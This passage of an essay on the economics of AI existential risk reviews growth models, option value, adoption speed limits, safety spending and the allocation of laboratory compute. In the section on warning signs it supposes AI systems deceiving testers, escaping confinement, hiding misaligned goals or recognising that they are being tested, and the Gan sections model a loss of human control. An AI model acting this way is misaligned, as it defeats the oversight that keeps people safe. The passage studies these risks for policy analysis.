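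Speeding up AI is also unlikely to bring every other technology forward by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result applies to a perfectly balanced acceleration, and they note that promoting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. In the two-level example, suppose the defences that make the world safe will arrive in year 100 regardless. Speeding up only the dangerous technology, so that the second level begins in year 25 instead of year 50, raises total risk from 18 to 22 percent. Delaying it to year 75 lowers the risk to 14 percent.

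Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which safety tools improve with time alone, regardless of technology. Humanity may survive if technology grows more slowly than in proportion to time, but catastrophe is certain if it grows faster than that. Alignment research could resemble those safety tools if it depends mostly on people slowly coming to understand the systems they build. If AI can do much of the research itself, safety and capability would advance together, and an AI speed-up would be closer to a balanced one. A reader raised a related worry in a discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, citing Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI. In that case, there would be a period when only unsafe AGI was available. A balanced speed-up would shorten that period, but faster progress on capabilities alone would lengthen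 it.

Rising wealth probably reduces risk too slowly to help much. The same reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100, and noted that faster growth appeared to raise the risk within the first century. The later version has the same problem. At the simulation's long-run rate, five years of growth would reduce the hazard rate by about 2 percent, for example from 0.100 to 0.098 percent a year. Even if AI raised growth to 10 percent a year, the hazard rate would take about 35 years to halve. A society facing superintelligence within a decade or two would have to decide to pay for safety long before it became rich enough for risk to fall along the Kuznets curve.

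### Thorstad's objection and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023), he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that it will, but finds it unconvincing. In the 2020 model consumption creates the danger, whereas Thorstad thinks technology drives the most worrying risks. The threat of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and spread biological materials. If consumption isn't the source of the danger, consuming less may not make a society much safer.

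Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to his objection. In the new formula, the hazard rises with technology even if safety policy stays the same. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on the earlier model, also defends the link between hazard and production. It argues that research papers do no damage by themselves, and that a civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons or advanced AI and never build them.

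The reply answers the objection as Thorstad first stated it, but the planner chooses a single x for the whole of society, and that choice works only if everyone follows it. A rich country that gives up risky products can still be harmed by a small group elsewhere that uses published knowledge to make a virus. The same applies to AI once the knowledge and equipment needed to build a dangerous system are widely available.

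Thorstad also questions whether more safety work would be enough. Protecting the Earth from asteroids better than we do today would require technology to deflect them, and someone might use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. In the later model, the question is whether β is larger than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that it is, and explain that otherwise humanity could not survive without giving up nearly all consumption. A hopeful result therefore requires this assumption, but that isn't evidence that safety spending can keep up with superintelligence.

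AI could also provide the safe future that Thorstad doubts, a possibility he mentions in a footnote but doesn't examine. In a discussion of Harris's summary, one commenter complained that AGI is the main reason people expect the dangerous period to end, and another replied that an AI able to fix everything forever is "severely unproven". If AI ends the danger, the case for growth depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, which the Kuznets curve doesn't cover, and no longer on rich people's willingness to pay for safety.

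Thorstad still doubts that governments would behave like the model's planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this limit, citing work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds current policy on existential risk far from optimal. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner maintain that slowing technology lowers total state risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasts long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. With AI, even a brief policy failure may be enough, because a single launch could be irreversible.

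Responding to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto against heavy regulation of AI, they also write that their model gives no reason why society should never give up much consumption for safety. In the model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings severe regulation sooner.

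## Going slowly in order to learn about harms

Except for Bostrom's planner, who waits for test results, the planners in these models know how dangerous the technology is and never learn more about it. Suppose that a planner with logarithmic utility in Jones's first model considers yearly extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent equally likely. A planner who has to choose without knowing which is correct should run the AI for seven or eight years, which raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.04. A planner who could find out first would run it for 40 years at the lower risk and never start it at the higher one, raising expected utility to 6.35.

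### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. It matters when a step is irreversible and useful information will arrive later.

In an example with invented numbers, a new technology brings benefits worth 10 a year for two years, but there is a 30 percent chance that it also does damage of 30 a year. The expected gain in each year is 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1. People will find out at the end of the first year whether the technology is harmful, and they don't discount the second year.

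If adoption is irreversible, adopting now brings an expected gain of 2 over the two years. A planner choosing only between "now" and "never" would therefore adopt now. But waiting a year, and then adopting only if the technology is safe, brings an expected gain of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Waiting gives up 1 in the first year but avoids a 30 percent chance of a net loss of 20 in the second, which is an expected loss of 6.

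If people could drop the technology as soon as they knew it was harmful, there would be no reason to wait. They would gain 1 in the first year and 7 in the second, for a total of 8.

### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. In their numerical illustration, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors that have switched by then can return to the old technology, while the rest cannot and suffer damage that grows with the new technology's capabilities.

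The planner learns by watching time pass. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. A sector should switch once the extra output it would gain this year exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the present value of the loss from being stuck).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. At the start, their product is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent a year. The sectors with the least potential damage switch first, and others follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. If every sector switched at the start, a disaster would leave half of the economy unable to switch back.

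In the illustration, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, the discount rate is 4 percent and potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The formula gives these adoption rates, provided that no disaster has happened:

| Year | Probability that the technology is harmful | Adoption if it grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | none | none |
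| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The faster technology starts spreading sooner but takes longer to reach every sector, because damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of 1/0.014, or 71, if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 1/0.002, or 500, if it grows by 3.8 percent. The benefits of a safe technology also become much larger, but most of them lie far in the future, so a planner who waits a few years still receives them.

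This result is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If the discount rate is 5 percent instead of 4, the same formula implies that the faster technology reaches every sector in about 32 years and the slower one in about 36. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The case for gradual adoption is much more robust than the case for adopting faster technologies more slowly.

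Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, a firm whose technology could do damage worth four times its output counts only half of that damage. Firms would then adopt the slower technology everywhere in about 31 years, while the planner would take 43. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

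A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would fix both problems, but to set it, regulators would need to know a great deal about every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a regulatory sandbox. Their version lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt freely and bars the rest from adopting until a set date.

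### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns as much about a technology by waiting as by using it, because a disaster is equally likely to come to light whether one sector has adopted the technology or all have. They defend this as a simplification and argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in Economic Policy in 2025), shows how much the results depend on this assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harm comes to light only through use.

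In his two-period model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody uses it, nobody learns anything. With the numbers from the earlier example, the expected gains over two years are:

| How people learn | Is adoption reversible? | No adoption in year one | Full adoption in year one | Best choice in year one |
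|---|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | No | 7 | 2 | No adoption |
| By waiting | Yes | 7 | 8 | Full adoption |
| By use | No | 1 | 2 | 58% adoption, worth 3 |
| By use | Yes | 1 | 8 | Full adoption |

When people learn only by use and can reverse course, adopting a technology can be worthwhile even if they expect it to do more harm than good at first. Suppose the chance of harm is 40 percent. The first year brings an expected loss of 2, but people drop the technology if it proves harmful, so the second year brings an expected gain of 6. Full adoption is worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of harm, compared with 33 percent if people could not learn.

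*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal *Economic Policy*, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" if only real-world use reveals harms. That goes too far when adoption is irreversible. In the third row of the table, a planner who couldn't learn anything would adopt everywhere, while one who can learn from use adopts in only 58 percent of the economy. A small trial does little damage if the technology proves harmful, because few users are stuck with it, whereas a trial across the whole economy leaves no part of it to protect. Learning has the opposite effect on a more pessimistic planner. At a 35 percent chance of harm, a planner who couldn't learn would refuse the technology, while one who can would try it in 46 percent of the economy.

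Gans reports the same pattern. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, though he accepts that AI's unintended effects will probably be hard to reverse.

The better assumption depends on the harm. Laboratories work well for new drugs and building materials, which behave much the same in a trial as they do in use. They are less helpful when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Gans's example is generative AI in schools, which may demotivate students at first but later give them more personal teaching. A short trial could pick up the harm and miss the benefit. A new social media algorithm, by contrast, could look harmless in a trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

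Gans also points out that countries can learn from one another's experience. Each then has a reason to let the others go first, so the world may experiment too little.

### A speed limit for a firm that knows more than its regulator

In practice, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it, and an AI company usually learns more than its regulator. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the company will learn or how much the company stands to gain. In their model, the company decides how far to scale up a technology, by making it more capable or deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures a large share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

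They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information, and she revises it as she learns. The company can choose any level up to the cap.

Their first theorem is that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee. The proof has two parts:

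1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case, no policy can do better than her own best plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that plan is worth.
2. The speed limit always delivers at least that much. If the company goes right up to the cap, society gets the regulator's plan. If it stays below, it has a reason to hold back, such as bad news or a wish to keep its options open. Any reason that persuades a company so keen on risk is also good enough for society.

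In the third row of the table, the regulator would set the first-year cap at 58 percent. A company with no extra information would adopt up to the cap, for an expected gain of 3. A company that could find out in advance whether the technology is harmful would adopt nothing if it was and go up to the cap if it wasn't. That would raise the expected gain to about 11, even though the regulator would never learn what the company knew. A tax can't provide the same guarantee, since a company with enough to gain would pay it and carry on.

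The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her policy. She might prefer a different one once the technology has advanced, or a company might hold back or rush ahead to influence later rules. Among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one she would never have a reason to replace. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, recommends a similar cap that adjusts as the regulator learns.

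The guarantee has three limits. First, although the regulator doesn't know how the company learns, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that she knows how she herself learns and starts with sound beliefs about the danger. If she is too optimistic, the cap will be too high. Second, they assume that a technology that harms society never benefits the company, which excludes platforms that profit from disinformation. Third, the cap limits how fast the technology advances, whereas Gan (2026) studies a limit on the danger itself in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

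### What carries over to extinction

Gans limits his argument to harms with recent precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weak cybersecurity. His argument can't justify launching a superintelligence to see whether it is safe. Early adoption is worthwhile in his model because people who discover a harm can act on it in the second period, and nobody could do that after extinction. If launching a superintelligence is the only way to learn whether it is safe, the planner again faces Jones's one-time gamble.

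Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting applies to existential risk, since extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible harm. Their method of limiting the damage does not apply. Adopting a technology in a few sectors at a time works because a disaster harms only the sectors that use it, but a misaligned superintelligence in a single laboratory could kill everyone, including people in sectors that never adopted AI. They measure damage as lost output and note that this measure may not suit existential risk.

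For extinction risk, the important thing to limit is how capable AI systems become, and a speed limit like Koh and Sanguanmoo's could do this. People would then learn from each generation of AI before building the next. But they would have to learn from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows exactly how capable a system must be to cause one.

Such systems can still provide warnings. One might try and fail to deceive its testers or escape from a confined computer. How much people can learn from the absence of such near misses depends on how likely a dangerous line of systems is to produce them. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the current approach leads to catastrophe, and three generations pass without a warning. If a dangerous approach would produce a visible warning in half of all generations and a safe one never would, the probability of catastrophe falls to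 1.4 percent. If a dangerous approach would produce a warning in only 5 percent of generations, the probability falls only to 8.7 percent.

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that this call now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is reasonable evidence about everyday harms but much weaker evidence about extinction, because a system that can't take over the world won't do so whether or not it is aligned.

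If misaligned systems hide their goals, as Häggström fears, an absence of warnings could even be a bad sign. Suppose a safe approach produces a false alarm in 10 percent of generations, while a dangerous one produces a warning in only 5 percent. Three generations without a warning would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to nearly 12. Running the same tests for longer wouldn't solve this. Researchers would need tests that a deceptive system is more likely to fail than an honest one, such as tests that examine its internal workings as well as its behaviour.

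Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in use for long enough, and for new information that changes how people interpret old signals. For instance, researchers might discover that a model which passed every test had recognised that it was being tested. If developers had not yet built its successors, they could redesign the tests first. But the discovery might come too late if they had already released a much more capable system based on those results.

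## Paying for safety with money and computing power

Safety research takes money and computers as well as time. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks what share of their income they should spend on making it safer. He values a statistical life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, avoiding it is worth about 5 percent of GDP a year, even if people place no value on future generations.

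This is what removing the whole risk would be worth. The right budget also depends on how much safety the money can buy.

### The rule for spending

In Jones's model, people live through one dangerous period, which lasts ten years in his baseline. They have an income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a utility of V, discounted by a factor β. People choose x to maximise

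u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

At the best x, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life),

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is in years of consumption. At $10 million and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

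For a fuller answer he needs to know how δ falls with spending. His baseline starts with a 1 percent risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. With γ = 2, the best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

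| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Dangerous period of 20 years | 10.2% |
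| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

More effective safety spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80 percent of the avoidable risk instead of 50 percent, people reach a lower risk with less money.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also runs the model 10 million times with random values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

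### Ten years of costs

These shares are too high by Jones's own measure, at least in the March 2025 version of the paper. He calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk in his baseline would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 158 percent of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause is a mismatch of units. The model compares the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption, with one year of safety spending, although people pay for ten years. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. The shares of 8.3, 15.8 and 23.2 percent would be correct for starting risks of 5, 10 and 20 percent, ten times the risks in the table. The simulated average of 8.1 percent is also too high.

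A large safety budget can still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Even if the risk is only 1 percent, people who value one future generation as he describes should spend about 5 percent of GDP on reducing it.

His baseline may also underestimate how much the first dollars would reduce risk. It implies that $100 billion would eliminate only about 0.2 percent of the avoidable risk, but the first projects funded may be much better than the average one. A simpler test, which doesn't rely on the model, is to value each life at $10 million. Spending $100 billion is then worthwhile if it saves at least 10,000 lives on average. For a population of 340 million, that means lowering the extinction risk by about 0.003 percentage points, such as from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.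 In slides from October 2025, Jones calls $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify. By this test he is right if researchers can use the money to reduce risk by even this small amount.

### Covid-19 and what the world spends now

Jones compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by limiting economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. An earlier study by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming it would kill 0.44 percent of them.

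The comparison with the pandemic shows that a rich society will accept large losses to avoid a small risk of death, but it is a weaker guide to how much to spend on AI safety. Jones concedes that the pandemic was fairly short and that nobody has shown 4 percent to be optimal. Nobody knows how a given sum would affect the safety of superintelligence either, whereas people knew that staying at home would reduce infections.

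Reliable totals for current safety spending are hard to find. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with the help of AI, claims that funding is too low by a factor of more than a thousand, or three orders of magnitude (OOMs). Measured against 1 percent of American GDP, which the post puts at $290 billion, this would mean current spending of less than $290 million a year. That figure is unaudited, but actual spending would have to be hundreds of times higher to reach $100 billion.

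Companies have published some figures on computing power for safety. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

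Jones suspects massive underinvestment in safety, because AI laboratories don't bear the risks they impose on everyone else. He asks whether governments should tax the specialised chips that AI runs on and use the revenue to subsidise safety. In his model, money spent on safety comes out of consumption and doesn't change the date AI arrives, although Gilson (2026), writing for the Stanford Graduate School of Business, describes it as diverted from the AI race. But a laboratory that moves its chips from building stronger systems to making them safer also changes how fast AI advances.

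### Dividing a laboratory's computers

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice in two papers from 2026. Both follow a leading laboratory through what he calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can do all software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed.

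The laboratory's computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed, half of it goes to capability research, which builds stronger models. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Capability research speeds up as compute grows and as better models help with the work.

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate per month is

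(h + k × speed) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state risk of using a model of a given capability, and k × speed is the transition risk of advancing to a stronger one. Both h and k rise with capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both risks in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves both risks at every later stage.

At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, would lower the probability to 40 percent. This implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. If the laboratory put every chip into safety, it would have 20 times as much safety compute but learn only 2.7 times as fast.

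### A ceiling and a deadline can conflict

A risk ceiling limits the hazard in any month. A development deadline limits how late each level of capability may arrive, so that a rival can't overtake the laboratory. Gan examines whether a regulator can promise to meet both limits before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. His ceiling is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and his deadline allows 12 months of delay.

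The conflict comes from the final system. With no safety knowledge at all, its state risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so the laboratory has to halve that risk 5.8 times. With all its compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The shortest possible time is

ln(57) / 0.236 = 17 months,

where 0.236 is the most that S can grow in a month. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay, so it can keep both promises.

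If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum time is 34 months, and no plan can stay within the limits on both danger and delay. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity, the regulator has to allow more danger or more delay, or find a less hazardous final system. Changing the order of the work doesn't help, because the laboratory needs the safety knowledge before the final system arrives and can't produce it any faster.

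A laboratory that obeys the ceiling can still run a high risk of catastrophe. A hazard of 4.9 percent a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than the probability at full speed. To be reasonably safe, the laboratory has to stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

### Learn first, then replay

Gan proposes a plan called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't improve its models. Then it follows the original development schedule one year late. By that time its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes to safety, which leaves no compute to serve customers until the takeoff period ends in month 30.

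Both of the plan's promises hold if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither offer a plan that works nor prove that none exists. Under the plan, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent if research is 69 percent as productive as assumed. If research is fully as productive as assumed, the risk is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent if AI development goes at full speed.

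Customers receive no services for the first two years and lose 13 percent of what they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is modest because compute grows so fast that the first two years would have provided only about 7 percent of the total. If AI develops more slowly, with a takeoff period of 36 months, customers wait four years and lose 43 percent of their five-year services.

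Gan's measure counts the services at full speed as certain, although most of them come after a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If services count only when humanity keeps control, the comparison reverses, and learn-then-replay delivers an expected total of about 80 percent of the five-year services (a 92 percent chance of receiving 87 percent), while full speed delivers little more than a quarter.

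A regulator with better evidence could impose a smaller loss. If she knew that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could learn for only 7.5 months and then keep serving customers with 39 percent of its compute. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, although customers would still lose about half of their services over the first two years. The risk at the assumed productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, because this plan ends with no margin below the ceiling.

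Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best at the very start of the takeoff period, where it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the laboratory moves its research compute to safety. This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's timing, in which the planner hurries to build a powerful system and pauses afterwards. Early models are fairly harmless to keep in use, and what researchers learn from them makes every later stage safer. The best date stays the same even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. If half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for stronger models, the best date moves to month nine, but waiting until then lowers the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 percent.

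Bostrom assumes a much larger jump than Gan does in the productivity of safety research once the system exists. He also counts the people who die of other causes during any delay, while Gan counts only loss of control and the services customers receive.

### Rules that fix shares and rules that fix risk

A regulator could also set the laboratory's compute shares directly. For example, the AI Futures Project describes compute floors, which are minimum shares for customers and for published safety research. Unlike a ceiling, which fixes the danger and lets the dates of AI advances vary, such a rule makes the dates predictable but leaves the danger dependent on how productive safety research turns out to be.

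Gan compares six rules, adjusting each to cause 12 months of delay, except for the safety floor, which causes none. He sets the risk at full speed to 75 percent in every case. The remaining risks are:

| Rule | Risk at assumed productivity | Risk if safety research is a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
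| Safety floor, with the extra compute taken from customers | 46% | 68% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% |
| Ceiling, met by slowing down when necessary | 65% | over 99% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 68% | 87% |

The rules that put a lot of compute into safety early do best. The ceiling does badly because, at the assumed productivity, the laboratory runs at full speed for 13 months and then slows down just enough to stay at the limit every month after that. Learn-then-replay obeys the same ceiling with a small fraction of the risk, so a regulator who sets a ceiling should also require safety work well before the laboratory reaches it.

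If the regulator did not loosen the ceiling when safety research proved a quarter as productive, the delay would grow to 52 months and the risk would be 95 percent. This comparison depends on Gan holding the full-speed risk at 75 percent. If he instead leaves the underlying dangers unchanged, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. The delay is still almost 33 months, far past the deadline.

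If researchers learned nothing from safety research, even compute floors would raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer at each dangerous level with no more protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue against slow progress on similar grounds.

### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

In a paper on allocation, Gan examines where extra safety compute should come from. The regulator again allows up to 12 months of delay, but now also limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

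Moving compute from customers to safety research immediately reduces the services they get but doesn't delay development. Taking the compute from capability research instead supports the same amount of safety research and gives knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives, so each unit of compute lowers the hazard by 25 percent more. But it postpones the finished system by about three days for each percentage point of compute moved.

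The loss from that delay depends on how much of capability research's compute can serve customers once the research ends. If all of it can do so immediately, customers' share of compute jumps to 95 percent. Finishing is then very valuable, so the compute for extra safety research should come from customers. If the hardware suits training but not customers' work, their share stays at 45 percent, and some of the compute should come from capability research as well. The break-even point is a final customer share of 63.5 percent.

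If the extra compute for safety comes only from the share that serves customers, the best plan puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start and reduces this to the usual 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its final level. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Spreading the same sacrifice evenly over the takeoff period would lower it only from 75 to 58 percent. At this budget, a plan that also takes compute from capability research lowers the probability by less than one percentage point more than the best plan that takes it only from customers.

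In the growth models of Jones and of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, societies spend a larger share on safety as they get richer. The laboratory in Gan's model devotes less compute to safety over time, relative to what customers receive. Using compute for safety early takes little away from customers, because the models they would use are still weak, and early knowledge protects against more of the danger ahead. The difference also comes from Gan's assumptions that the danger ends with the takeoff period and that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount. If the part of safety research that needs compute sped up as total compute grew, one of the reasons for starting early would disappear.

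A remaining risk of 51 percent is still terrible, but it reflects a very small sacrifice. Two months of services early in the takeoff period amount to only 0.4 percent of five years' services. Putting the plans from both papers on that scale shows how quickly the risk falls as customers give up more. All the figures use Gan's assumed productivity, and customers' share returns to 45 percent after the takeoff period:

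| Plan | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | none | 75% |
| Best plan found with the main budget | 0.4% | 50% |
| Best plan found with three times that budget | 1.1% | 28% |
| Best plan found with six times that budget | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Cheapest learn-then-replay plan | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn-then-replay with no customers until month 30 | 13% | 2% |

The first sacrifices reduce risk far more, relative to their size, than later ones. Raising the sacrifice from zero to 2.2 percent of services lowers risk by 60 percentage points, while raising it from 4.1 to 13 percent lowers risk by only six. That last increase mainly protects against safety research being less productive than expected. Only the two learn-then-replay plans are designed to stay within the monthly ceiling.

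The finding that compute for safety should come from serving customers is fragile because it assumes that half of compute goes to capability research. If the share is above 64 percent, taking a given amount of compute from research delays it less, and the compute should come from research whatever happens afterwards. Anthropic's accounts suggest that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73 percent or more includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be above or below 64 percent.

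The answer also depends on how quickly extra AI services lose value to customers, much as Jones's results depend on the curvature of utility. Gan assumes that four times the services are worth twice as much. If they are worth only about 1.4 times as much, the losses from taking compute from customers become large sooner, and research should be worthwhile in every case. Short-run data on demand for AI services suggest a value closer to the lower figure, though customers may find more uses for them over time.

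### The number nobody has measured

Neither paper has been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked the output and takes responsibility for it. He took the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and describes his results as consequences of those judgments, not estimates. One group of forecasters puts the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent.

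Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the starting risk, so a laboratory that starts with a less dangerous system must still halve the risk as many times, which takes as many months. If the ceiling stayed at 4.9 percent, a less dangerous system would need fewer halvings and the conflict would ease.

The model also assumes that laboratories obey, that the danger ends when the final system arrives, and that outside assessors can determine the hazard in a given month. A separate paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), applies the model to competing laboratories. Regulators would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both. In Gan's comparison of rules, if a fifth of safety compute also made models more capable, a ceiling met by slowing down would raise the risk of catastrophe from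 75 to 99 percent.

The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured how much hazard that research removes. Gan derives his figure of 8.3 percent a month by assuming that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a different policy, in which assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan chose to treat that policy as a one-year pause. If a one-year pause would lower the risk only to 60 percent, his formulas imply that ordinary safety research removes about 3.6 percent of later hazard a month. Meeting the same ceiling would then take more than 31 months, and the deadline allows 30.

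## Why competing developers go faster than a planner would

Unlike a planner, an AI company that speeds up keeps much of the gain from finishing first, while people outside the company would bear nearly all of the loss from extinction. Economists call this kind of cost to outsiders an externality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion. One can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by working faster, but doing so adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The faster pace brings the company an expected $100 billion. The added risk costs it about $6 billion in expected profits, and if its 5,000 employees value their lives at $10 million each, the risk costs them another $500 million. At the same value per life, the cost to 340 million Americans is $34 trillion. Society doesn't gain the $100 billion either, because the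 rival loses the same amount.

### A race that both sides would rather avoid

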